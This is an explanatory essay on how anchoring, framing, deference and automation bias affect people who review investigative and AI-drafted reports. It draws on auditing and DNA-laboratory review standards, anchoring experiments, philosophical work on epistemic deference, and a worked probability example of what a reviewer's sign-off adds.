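# Anchoring and deference when people review investigative and AI-generated reports

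## What a reviewer of a report is asked to do

An investigative report describes what someone found by examining evidence. Accident investigators, auditors, forensic laboratories and compliance departments write such reports, and language models now draft some of them. In most of these settings, a second person must approve the report before anyone acts on it. That reviewer seldom repeats the investigation. They read the report, often starting with its conclusions, and then check as much of the evidence as time allows, which may be none. A reviewer who works in this order may add less scrutiny than their approval implies, because their judgment may shift toward the report's conclusion (anchoring) or they may simply take the author's word for it (deference).

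### The record, the report and the reviewer

The *underlying record* of an investigation is its raw material: logs, images, recordings, interviews and data. *Government Auditing Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rules for public-sector auditors, classifies this material by how the auditor obtained it. Physical evidence comes from directly inspecting people, property or events. Documentary evidence is material that already existed, such as invoices, letters and database extracts. Testimonial evidence comes from interviews, questionnaires and similar methods.

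The report is a selection from that record. Its author chose a question, read some of the material and wrote down what they thought mattered. Most of the record should be left out. GAO advises auditors to make a report no longer than its message needs, because extra detail can obscure the message. A reviewer therefore cannot treat every omission as a fault.

The reviewer gives the report a named approval, or *sign-off*, which lets everyone who handles it later treat it as checked. How much assurance the sign-off can give depends on how much of the record the reviewer can reach. GAO tells auditors to keep documentation that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could follow from the procedures and evidence to the conclusions. Auditors can list file numbers instead of including copies of the documents they examined, so a reviewer who wants the originals may have to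 retrieve them. Forensic DNA laboratories in the United States work under a similar rule. According to SWGDAM's *QAS 2025 Guidance Document* (2025), in which a working group of DNA scientists explains the FBI's laboratory standards, the file must let another qualified analyst interpret the data if the analyst who reported it is absent.

### Three jobs behind one signature

"Please review this" can mean at least three different pieces of work.

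The lightest task is proofreading. The reviewer checks that details such as names, headings and page numbers are consistent within the report and follow the house rules, and that the required paragraphs appear in the required order. DNA laboratories call this administrative review, which the FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025) define as a check for consistency with laboratory policy and for "editorial correctness". SWGDAM notes that the reviewer need never have qualified as a DNA analyst. That is sensible for proofreading, and it indicates that proofreading checks little of the science.

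Checking claims against the record is slower. The reviewer takes a statement in the report, finds the evidence for it and compares the two. Government auditors have a procedure for this called referencing. As GAO describes it, an experienced auditor from outside the audit confirms that the report gives its facts, figures and dates correctly, that the evidence on file supports the findings, and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Referencing depends on *traceability*, which is how easily a reader can get from a claim to the exact evidence for it.

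The most demanding task is to reach an independent judgment. The reviewer starts with the record, works out what happened, and only then compares that answer with the author's. DNA laboratories do something close to this before they upload a profile to the state database or search it there. SWGDAM expects two concordant assessments of the DNA types by that point, typically one from the reporting analyst and one from a second qualified person. For single-source samples, approved software may replace both human readings. Two assessments amount to two judgments only if the second person works out the DNA types instead of just approving the first reading.

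The word "independent" hides some of these differences. The NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Technical Review* (2025) describes technical review in the city's forensic biology laboratory as an independent evaluation. Reviewers may not review cases they wrote up. They also may not review the work of higher-level staff, which removes one obvious reason to defer. The reviewer compares the reported DNA profiles with the raw or analysed data, but does so on a completed case, with the report to hand. The review is independent in the sense that a different person does it, but that person already knows the reported answer.

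That reviewer also relies on other people's reviews. Laboratories process samples from many cases together in batches, and a colleague will already have reviewed the control samples for each batch. The case reviewer does not have to examine them and can take the pass or fail result from a summary sheet. This division of labour is ordinary and probably unavoidable, but it means that the last person to sign a file is signing off on some things they have not looked at.

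Laboratories distinguish proofreading from checking. In New York, the reviewer may correct typos, headings and bold type without consulting the author, but a change that could affect the results sends the case back to the analyst. The distinction is harder for an outsider to see afterwards. Intermountain Forensics (2022), a DNA laboratory, defines technical and administrative review separately but records both on one form, with a name, a signature and a date. SWGDAM allows one qualified person to do both reviews together. These organisations at least have written definitions. In an office that has none and ends its reports with "Reviewed by", a later reader cannot tell whether the signature stands for proofreading, checking or a fresh judgment.

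### One report, several ways to fail

An invented case helps distinguish the possible failures. A storage tank at a chemical plant overflows during the night shift. An investigator writes a four-page report and concludes on the first page that the night operator caused the overflow by not watching the level. The report correctly gives 02:15 as the time the level passed the safe limit, but wrongly gives 02:47 as the time the operator closed the inlet valve. The control system's log shows 02:27, so the operator took 12 minutes to act, not 32. The maintenance log shows that two days earlier a technician had disabled the tank's high-level alarm for a repair and never switched it back on. The report doesn't mention the alarm. The plant's safety manager has to sign the report.

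If she proofreads, she will find nothing, because the times are in order and the operator's name is spelled correctly. If she checks each claim against the logs, she will find the false time, but she will find the alarm only by luck or by asking what should have warned the operator. Asking that question is part of forming her own judgment.

If she signs the report unchanged, she makes two errors. Approving the incorrect 02:47 is an *error of commission*, which means accepting something false that the report states. Missing the alarm is an *error of omission*, which means failing to notice something important that the report leaves out. If the operator was not to blame, approving the conclusion is another error of commission, which resulted from the omission. These terms describe her errors but not their causes, and several causes are possible.

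*Anchoring* occurs when a value or conclusion that a person sees first pulls their judgment toward it by more than its worth as evidence justifies. An anchored manager still checks the record. After reading that the operator was inattentive, she opens both logs and finds the true time and the alarm. She then amends the report to say that the operator was mainly at fault and the alarm contributed, although she would have put the alarm first if she had read the logs before the report. Moving a little toward the investigator's conclusion is correct, because he spent days with the record and his conclusion is itself some evidence. Nobody can therefore tell from one reviewer's verdict whether she was anchored, and finding out requires a comparison with similar people who judged the same record without seeing the conclusion.

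*Framing* is the choice of question, scope, categories and emphasis through which a report presents its facts. It can mislead even when every sentence is true and the report states no conclusion. Suppose the investigator had called his report "Operator response to the overflow", confined it to the hour of the incident, and sorted the possible causes into lapses of attention and breaches of procedure. A careful and sceptical manager might then spend an afternoon on whether the operator had been attentive, and never consider the alarm, because it had gone offline two days earlier and fits neither category.

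Auditing rules only partly prevent a report from leaving out an important question. GAO wants auditors to state their objectives neutrally and to say which issues were outside the scope if readers might assume otherwise. But a finding counts as complete when it meets the objectives the auditors set. Auditors who set out only to establish the condition of a programme need not look for the cause. If some of the evidence turns out to be weak, they may redefine the objectives or scope so that the audit no longer needs it. These practices are reasonable when the report discloses them. Still, an investigator can answer the chosen question well without asking a more important one, and a reviewer who tests the report against its own objectives will not notice the omission.

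*Deference* means accepting a conclusion because of who or what produced it, without judging the evidence oneself. The manager defers if she signs without opening either log because the investigator has done good work for twenty years. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes the full form of deference as replacing one's own reasons with those of an authority who is reliably better at the question, and extends the idea from human experts to AI systems. Deferring is not a mistake in itself, and there is a serious case for it. The problem at the plant is that other people will take the manager's signature to mean that a second person examined the matter.

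Deference and anchoring can look the same from outside, since in both cases the manager ends up near the investigator's view. Asking the manager how she reached her view would often distinguish them. If she deferred, she can say that she relied on the investigator, but if she was anchored, she would sincerely say that she had made up her own mind.

*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system's output over contrary information, or failing to look for what the system missed. Suppose that software wrote the overflow report from the plant's data. The manager sees 02:27 in the control log and assumes that she has misread it, because the software takes its times straight from the system. Or she never looks into the alarms, because the software normally lists any that matter. Automation bias can therefore produce either sort of error. It overlaps with deference, but accepting a machine's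 output is often sensible. The word "bias" applies only when the reviewer overrode good contrary information or stopped looking too soon.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, refers to automation bias. The paper also quotes a European Parliament warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, and that putting a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective.

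A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, so a reviewer's particular failure needs to be identified first. Keeping the conclusion from the manager until she has read the logs might help if she tends to anchor on it, but it won't help if she was never going to open the logs.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

A reviewer can check the false time by comparing "02:47" in the report with the control log. Referencing also works from statement to evidence, as does any check that starts from the text. The four pages do not mention the disabled alarm, so they give the manager nothing to look up. Better traceability would not change that, because it only links claims already in the report to their evidence.

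The reviewer has two other ways to find an omission. She can read the record itself, but it may have thousands of entries, while the report has perhaps forty checkable statements. Or she can use what she already knows. If she knows that tanks like this one have high-level alarms, she can ask why the report doesn't mention one. That takes knowledge of tanks as well as care. Unlike checking the report's statements, looking for omissions has no definite end.

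GAO treats accuracy and completeness as separate qualities, and it requires auditors to disclose significant facts known to them whose absence could mislead a knowledgeable reader. This duty falls on the author and covers only facts the author knows, so if the plant's investigator never opened the maintenance log, he would have concealed nothing. The supervisor's review has to cover the evidence that *supports* the findings. The log supports none of them, so a supervisor could comply fully with this rule without seeing it.

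Some rules help a reviewer find omissions by providing a list to compare with the report. SWGDAM says that the final report must address every item on which the laboratory tried to isolate DNA, whatever the result, so a reviewer can compare the items tested with the items reported. The NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner requires the reviewer to search a police evidence database for further items only in sexual assault cases, even when the kit has already yielded a male DNA profile. Such rules catch only the kinds of omission that somebody foresaw. A rule that every overflow report must give the status of each alarm on the tank would have caught the omission in the overflow report, but a plant is most likely to write that rule after such an overflow.

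### Three questions about the signature

How far anyone should rely on a reviewer's sign-off depends partly on whether anchoring occurs when people review whole reports. Much of what psychologists know about anchoring comes from simpler tasks, such as estimating a number, so applying it to reports is an inference. The effect could be weaker for reports, because the evidence in them might help a reviewer correct the conclusion, or stronger, because the arguments might make the conclusion harder to resist.

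It is also unclear whether the effect occurs with AI-written reports. A reviewer may trust software more or less than a colleague, and may have only a vague idea of the mistakes the software tends to make.

The remaining question is whether the way a report is made changes the effect. The same four pages could come from one investigator, from two who worked separately and then compared notes, or from a program that links every sentence to a log entry. The manager would read the same text each time, but her reasons to believe it and her ways of finding out if it is wrong would differ.

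## How an earlier report steers a reviewer's judgment

In the best-known anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, a figure few of them knew, was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

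The *anchoring index* expresses the size of such an effect. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the two groups' estimates differed by as much as their anchors did. The index only compares the two groups, so it does not show what people would have said without a wheel or which group came closer to the truth. In this experiment, any index above 0 reflected a mistake, because the wheel, unlike an investigator's conclusion, held no information about the question.

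### What an anchor does to a reader's thinking

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the value they have, move toward an answer that seems right, and stop too soon. People can also generate the starting value themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A reviewer could similarly extrapolate from the first few entries in a log, even if she has never seen the report.

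Insufficient adjustment is a less convincing explanation of anchoring when the starting value is plausible. In *Blind or Biased?*, a review of courtroom research, Englich (2006) points out that people have no reason to move away from a value they find acceptable. She cites experiments by Epley and Gilovich in which insufficient adjustment seemed to matter only for unacceptable values that people had generated themselves. An investigator's conclusion is usually plausible and comes from somebody else, so insufficient adjustment may not explain its influence on a reviewer.

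Strack and Mussweiler proposed an explanation that fits reports better, which they called *selective accessibility*. Suppose a judge hears a demand for five years in prison. To consider whether five years could be right, she recalls facts that would justify it, such as the defendant's use of force. When she then decides on a sentence, those facts come to mind more easily than the mitigating ones, so she relies on a slanted selection of facts, even though all of them are real.

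Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this with legal experts who had just considered a high or low sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. Before passing sentence, the experts sorted words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had considered the high demand sorted the incriminating words much faster. This supports the model, although sorting speed is only an indirect measure of what someone is thinking about. Two of the three researchers had also proposed the model.

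A reviewer's search of the record can be as selective as her memory. The manager at the chemical plant, who has read that an inattentive operator let the tank overflow, will probably look for signs of inattention, such as how long he took to close the valve. Englich describes this sort of *confirmatory search*, in which people look for what a hypothesis predicts, as a general tendency. It is often sensible, but it misleads when the same fact would be just as likely under another explanation. An inattentive operator might well take 12 minutes to close the valve, but so might an attentive operator whose alarm never sounded. If the delay is equally probable in both cases, it may feel like confirmation, but it gives the manager no reason to prefer either explanation.

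She can notice this only if she has the other explanation in mind. In the United Nations experiment, every other percentage was an obvious alternative to the anchor. A reviewer has to think of alternative causes for herself, and she may never try once the report has given her a good one. EZ-pdh's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis*, an online training course, warns investigators that working from a hypothesis can lead them to ignore information that does not fit it and fail to consider other explanations. This warning is practical advice rather than an experimental result, but it seems at least as relevant to reviewers, who are given a hypothesis by the report.

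A reviewer may also stop once she has found what the report mentions. The manager might correct the valve time from the control log and put the file away without opening the maintenance log. Radiologists similarly worry that finding one abnormality makes them less likely to find a second. Experiments on single estimates cannot test whether reviewers stop early, because their participants have no file to search.

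### Professionals with evidence in front of them

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale tested whether estate agents in Tucson would ignore an anchor when they had plenty of other evidence. Plous, in the book chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, describes the experiment. Dozens of agents each spent twenty minutes in and around a house. They also received a ten-page packet of the information that agents normally use to value a property, including recent sales nearby. The packets for each house differed only in the list price, which the researchers had set at 4 percent or 11 to 12 percent above or below the official appraisal. For a house with an appraisal of $135,000, the agents gave these average figures:

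| List price in the packet | Agents' estimate of the appraised value | Lowest offer they would accept as the seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

Agents who saw the highest list price estimated the appraisal at $14,550 more than agents who saw the lowest. The list prices differed by $30,000, so the index is just under 0.5. Most of this effect comes from the agents who saw the lowest price. Between list prices of $129,900 and $149,900, the estimates rose by only about $2,000, an index of 0.1. The agents who saw the highest list price also came closest to the official appraisal.

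Only about one agent in ten named the list price among their top three considerations. Some may not have wanted to admit using it, but Plous thinks many did not know they had. If so, asking a reviewer whether the report influenced her will not reliably show whether it did.

The agents could have defended using the list price, since whoever set it presumably knew something about the house. Psychologists call it a *conversational inference* when people assume that someone who mentions a figure has a reason for it. To rule this out, *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) used anchors that were obviously random. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and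 were told that the number was random. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to always give three or nine.

In both experiments the higher demand led to longer sentences. An article on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand website, reports average sentences of about five and eight months in the dice experiment. Those rounded figures give an index of roughly 0.5. Yet 79 percent of the junior lawyers said the dice result was not relevant to their decision.

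More ordinary sentencing demands have a similar effect. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004) report that judges who considered a demand of 34 months passed sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. The anchoring index is about 0.36, the same as for the wheel.

Another experiment in Englich's review is closer to a reviewer's situation. It tested defence lawyers, whose job is to argue against the prosecutor. They read about a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences, although none reported trying to move toward the prosecutor. The researchers then gave these recommendations and the prosecutor's demand to a second group of legal professionals acting as judges. The prosecutor's demand affected their sentences too,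 mostly through the defence lawyers' recommendations. A second opinion from somebody who has seen the first can therefore strengthen the first opinion's influence while appearing to balance it.

Experience in criminal law did not protect the people acting as judges from anchoring. Those with experience were more confident in their sentences, but their confidence was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them. Expertise helped slightly more in studies of prices. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67 percent for estate agents and 86 percent for students, so the anchor influenced the agents somewhat less, but still strongly. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, earlier research found that very precise prices, such as €978,781.63, strengthen anchoring among amateurs but can backfire with experts.

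Reading the evidence first may not be enough to prevent anchoring. In the sentencing experiments, participants read the case before they saw the demand, and the demand still influenced them. They had not yet committed to a sentence when they saw it.

### How well the findings hold up

Anchoring has survived replication better than many findings in social psychology. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites a replication project by Klein and colleagues that found effects two to three times as large as those in the original studies. Anchoring also affects people's judgments on subjects they have already thought about. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chances of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before they gave their estimates, he asked some of them whether the probability was above or below 1 percent, and others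 whether it was above or below 90 or 99 percent. Those given the low anchor made lower estimates than people who saw no anchor, and those given a high anchor made higher ones.

The courtroom results are harder to extend to real decisions. Many of those experiments first asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that no judge has to answer that question in court, and that in one study the anchoring effect disappeared when the question was left out. The objection is perhaps weaker for reviewers like the plant manager, who does have to consider whether "operator error" is right.

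Imhoff and Nickolaus left out the comparison question in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with police, medical and witness reports, the relevant law and closing arguments from both sides. The prosecution demanded 105 or 153 months in prison, and the defence proposed 27 or 75. Both sides' proposals influenced the students' sentences, so the effect does not depend on an artificial comparison or a sparse case file.

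The order of the two demands made no difference. This conflicts with experiments by Englich and Rost, who found lower sentences when the defence's demand came first. Imhoff and Nickolaus planned their sample to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small effect of order. Their students could also turn back to the earlier demand, as a reader of a report can.

Their data best fitted the idea that the prosecution's demand influenced some students and the defence's influenced others. Reviewers could differ in the same way. A moderate average shift toward a report's conclusion might come from a few people who adopted it completely and many who were hardly affected, and those two groups would need different remedies.

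Researchers also dispute whether some of these results show a bias at all. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that a judge who moves toward the parties' demands may be combining useful information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes a stronger version of this argument about an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class and told them that an AI model offering recommendations was 85 percent accurate. In the main test the model was only 58 percent accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. Workers with 25 seconds to decide rejected the reversed recommendations more often than workers with 10 seconds, which Rastogi and colleagues interpreted as reduced anchoring.

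Collins objects that anyone who believed the 85 percent figure had good reason to follow the model. He adds that the workers' answers cannot show whether they adjusted away from the recommendation or deferred to it unless they saw a reason not to. His objection is convincing for that experiment, but it does not apply to the dice, which gave the lawyers no information about the case.

### From a number to an account of what happened

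An anchoring index requires numerical answers, so it can't be calculated for a conclusion such as "The operator caused the overflow." Researchers would have to compare how many reviewers blame the operator among those who have seen the conclusion and those who haven't. The experiments above did not do this with investigative reports, but a few other findings go beyond numerical estimates.

In simulated injury cases that Englich cites, plaintiffs who asked for more money received larger awards, and participants also thought it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury. The amount requested therefore changed a judgment about cause, the kind of judgment a reviewer of an accident report has to make. Plous describes a study of murder verdicts in which jurors who considered the possible verdicts from harshest to most lenient reached harsher verdicts than jurors who started with the lenient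 ones. This suggests that a starting point can affect choices between categories as well as numerical estimates.

Plous also cites an experiment in which positive or negative essays changed people's opinions of the SALT II arms control treaty. Essays are more like reports than dice are, but they contain arguments, which may simply have persuaded the readers. Evidence from real courts has the same problem. Ebbesen and Konečni, cited by Imhoff and Nickolaus, found that probation officers' suggestions heavily influenced sentences at a felony court in California. The judge received the suggestion before any other information, much like a reviewer who reads a report's conclusion first. But the officer and the judge were responding to the same crime and would often have agreed anyway.

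Englich and Rost tried to separate the effect of the prosecution's demand from the effect of the defence's arguments. Participants read either the three strongest or the three weakest defence arguments in a shoplifting case, and either a high or a low sentencing demand from the prosecution. The demand affected the sentences they gave, but the quality of the arguments did not, even though participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. This is worrying for anyone who relies on careful reasoning to correct a conclusion. However, participants had to choose a number of months, and a numerical demand may influence that kind of decision more than it would influence a judgment about what caused an accident.

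An anchor's influence seems fairly specific to the question it addresses. Strack and Mussweiler found that an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. By analogy, a conclusion about who caused an overflow might strongly affect a reviewer's view of the operator but have less effect on her answer to a separate question about the plant's alarms. This would help her only if she thought to ask about the alarms.

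Given these findings, it is reasonable to expect that a long report's stated conclusion will shift a reviewer's judgment toward it, even if she knows the field and reads the evidence. The findings do not show how large the shift would be, or how much it matters whether she reads the conclusion before or after the evidence. It would be a mistake to apply an index of 0.36 or 0.5 to reports.

### How framing limits what a reviewer asks

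An investigator may take much of a report's framing from a manual before seeing any evidence. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that each contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models, and generally considered people, technology, organisation and information as factors. The researchers argue that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of the model they use.

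A reader may not notice the accident model behind a report. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, notes in an article on accident analysis that such models are rarely visible or explicitly recognised, and gives falling dominoes and slices of Swiss cheese as examples. In a domino model, each event causes the next. An investigator at the plant would work backwards from the overflow to the open valve, and from the valve to the operator who closed it late. He could easily miss the alarm, because it didn't sound and so left no event to trace. In a Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when there are holes in several layers of defence. The alarm is one of those layers, so the same investigator would have to ask why it had failed.

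The wording of the question has a similar effect. "Why did the operator respond late?" presupposes that he was late and prompts answers about him, while "What should have stopped the tank overflowing?" prompts a list of safeguards. A report's narrow time window is hard to notice because the timeline within it can be complete and accurate.

Narrow categories hide omissions in the same way. If the overflow report had included a heading for "condition of safety equipment", the investigator would have had to write about the alarm or leave a visible blank.

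Framing also affects what the organisation does next. Lundberg and colleagues pair their principle with another, "what you find is what you fix", because the causes in a report typically become the specific problems that people try to solve. If the overflow report blames inattention, it will probably recommend retraining the operator. A reviewer who checks whether the recommendation follows from the cause will find that it does, which may reassure her. But the cause and the recommendation both came from the same initial choice of what to look for, so their agreement is no evidence that the choice was right.

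Lundberg and colleagues studied manuals and did not test how reports affect their readers. A reviewer can bring her own model of accidents. For example, an engineer who usually thinks in layers of protection might ask about the alarm however the investigator framed the report. The risk is probably greatest when the reviewer and the investigator learned from the same manual, which is likely when both work for the same organisation.

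## When relying on a report is reasonable

A reviewer who moves toward a report's conclusion may be doing the sensible thing. The manager at the chemical plant has other work to do, and the investigator has already spent days on the overflow. The case for simply accepting his conclusion has three premises:

1. He has seen more of the evidence than she has.
2. On questions like this one, he is right more often than she would be if she judged alone.
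3. Checking his work would take time that she could put to better use.

People rely on much the same argument when they take a doctor's advice. But each premise can fail, and a reviewer often can't easily tell when one has.

The investigator has seen more evidence than the manager, but he never opened the maintenance log. If the manager remembers the alarm repair, she has evidence he lacks, and it may matter more than everything in his file.

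To know that an investigator is usually right, a reviewer needs some record of his successes and failures. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, an accident investigator may never learn whether he named the right cause. Twenty years of approved reports are weak evidence of his accuracy if reviewers approved them because they trusted him. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) cites the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right.

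Whether a report is worth checking depends on the stakes. Suppose five reports in every hundred contain a serious error, and an hour's check of each report finds four of the five. The plant would then catch one error for every 25 hours of checking. That much time is justified if the error would lead to another overflow, but far too much for a misspelled name.

### Whether the author's view should replace the reviewer's reasons

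Even if all three premises hold, the manager still has to decide what to do with the evidence she has. Joseph Raz, writing about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who extended his idea to belief, hold that an authority's view *preempts* a person's own reasons. The person keeps those reasons in mind but no longer counts them. Lackey holds that an expert's view is one more piece of evidence, often a weighty one, which a person should add to the rest.

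Raz's main argument, which Lackey quotes, is that someone less reliable than an authority would do better to always side with it than to make up her own mind and then give its view some extra weight. If she only gives it extra weight, she is wrong as often as the authority when she ends up agreeing with it, but as often as she ever was when she holds out. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, which would make them right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

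Lackey replies that other policies would do better still, such as following the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful. The experiment with the lights makes this possibility easy to miss, because nobody watching them has any evidence about the next flash. A reviewer often has evidence about the case she is reviewing.

Another argument for preemption fits reports more closely. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann imagines Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Einstein has almost certainly considered the ordinary experiences that make his claim seem odd to her. If she weighs those experiences alongside his verdict, she risks counting the same evidence twice and ending up with a worse judgment than his. Double counting can also make a reviewer too sure that a report is right. The manager reads that the operator was inattentive, looks at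 how long he took to close the valve, and feels more certain. But the investigator had already used that delay to reach his conclusion, so the delay adds little support for it.

Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert has strayed outside his field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. The overflow report probably fails the first and third conditions. A manager who knows about the alarm has evidence that the investigator missed, and two competent engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the alarm or the operator was the main cause. So even someone who firmly believes in preemption can let the manager use what she knows.

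The sharpest disagreement is about claims that seem absurd. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient recognises the absurdity only by using the background knowledge that the doctor's word was supposed to replace. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails, and argues that the patient needs grounds from outside the doctor's specialism, such as knowing that other doctors disagree.

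He accepts that laypeople will sometimes have to believe things that sound ridiculous, because some of them are true. If someone tied a rope tightly around the equator and then added 12 metres to it, the rope could sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people guess the gap would be almost nothing. So a reviewer who feels that a finding can't be right has good reason to open the file before rejecting it.

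For reviewers, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Grundmann concedes in a note that an expert's word displaces other reasons only partly when the evidence of expertise is weak. Reviewers' evidence is usually weak, since few have a measured error rate for the report's author. The reasonable course is then to give the report a good deal of weight and still count what the reviewer knows independently.

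*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that preemption has especially awkward results when a person and an authority already agree, which is another reason it fits badly with review. Suppose a manager works out from the logs that the operator was at fault, then finds the same conclusion in the report. Under preemption, she should replace her reasons with the fact that the investigator thinks so, even though her own reasons made her signature worth having.

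Lackey also gives an example that is close to signing off on a report. Matilda, an oncologist, has a patient whose test results arrive on her day off. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda may well know that this is true, but Lackey argues that she should not simply assert it to the patient as his specialist, because she could not answer his questions about it. Similarly, a manager who signs a sound report without opening the file may reasonably believe it, but she can't defend it to an inspector who asks why she ruled out equipment failure.

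*Epistemic Deference to AI* applies the dispute to AI systems and favors weighing. These systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, and users may assume that a system has already considered everything they know. The paper proposes that people defer to a demonstrably reliable system by default, but not when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. It adds that few current systems would easily qualify for this default. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, although a reviewer would still need to know how often the system is right.

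These exceptions and Grundmann's conditions share a practical weakness. A reviewer who never opens the record will rarely come across evidence the author missed, so she is unlikely to notice when she should stop deferring.

### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists measure reliance on an adviser with the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

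If the manager first guesses that the operator took 20 minutes to close the valve, the report gives 32, and she settles on 26, the weight is (26 − 20) ÷ (32 − 20) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the report and 1 if she adopts its figure. It can fall outside this range if she moves away from the report's figure or overshoots it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that this happens in perhaps fewer than 5 percent of cases.

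*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, explains that people should give advice a weight of at least 0.5, where 0.5 is equal to the weight on their own estimate, when the adviser is at least as accurate as they are. People generally give less. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* reports an average of 0.39 from a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, and 0.2 to 0.3 from an earlier review. Psychologists call this shortfall *egocentric discounting*. It costs participants money in experiments, but *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, suggests that it may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting too easily can turn out very badly.

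This seems to conflict with the anchoring experiments, in which participants were swayed too much by other people's numbers, but the order of events may explain the difference. In advice experiments, participants commit to their own estimate before they see anyone else's. People may give too much weight to whichever number comes first, which in these experiments is their own. If so, a reviewer who judged the record before reading the report might give its author too little credit. That would be a drawback of *blind verification*, in which the second checker does not know the first conclusion.

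Recent work does not clearly show that people rely on AI more than on human experts. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the estimated weight was 0.65 for recommendations from an "enterprise" AI and 0.55 for those from either a "personal" AI or a human expert. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert). The weight-of-advice formula, with some exclusions, gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. A difference of 0.1 between two such studies could easily come from how the weight was calculated.

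Nobody can calculate a weight of advice for a reviewer who reads the report first, because she has no initial estimate. An organisation can still ask how much information her approval adds.

### What the second signature adds

Suppose either the operator's inattention or the disabled alarm caused the overflow, and the two are equally likely before anyone investigates. The investigator and the manager each identify the right cause 80 percent of the time when they judge alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. They both name the right cause with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both name the wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree with probability 0.68, and when they agree, they are right 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94 percent, of the time.

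Now suppose that the manager copies the report's conclusion 70 percent of the time and judges alone otherwise. She approves a correct report with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and a wrong one with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Over a thousand reports of this kind, the two ways of reviewing give these results:

| | Manager always judges alone | Manager copies 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
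| Correct reports approved | 640 | 752 |
| Wrong reports approved | 40 | 152 |
| Correct reports rejected | 160 | 48 |
| Wrong reports rejected | 160 | 48 |
| Chance that an approved report is right | 94% | 83% |
| Share of wrong reports caught | 80% | 24% |

The investigator's conclusion was 80 percent likely to be right before review. An independent reviewer's approval raises that to 94 percent, while approval from the manager who often copies the investigator's conclusion raises it to only 83 percent.

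Her rejections remain just as informative. She never rejects a report when she is copying, so every rejection comes from her own reading of the evidence. In both columns, a rejected report has an even chance of being wrong, although the number of rejections falls from 320 to 96. An organisation should therefore take a dissent seriously even from a reviewer who nearly always approves.

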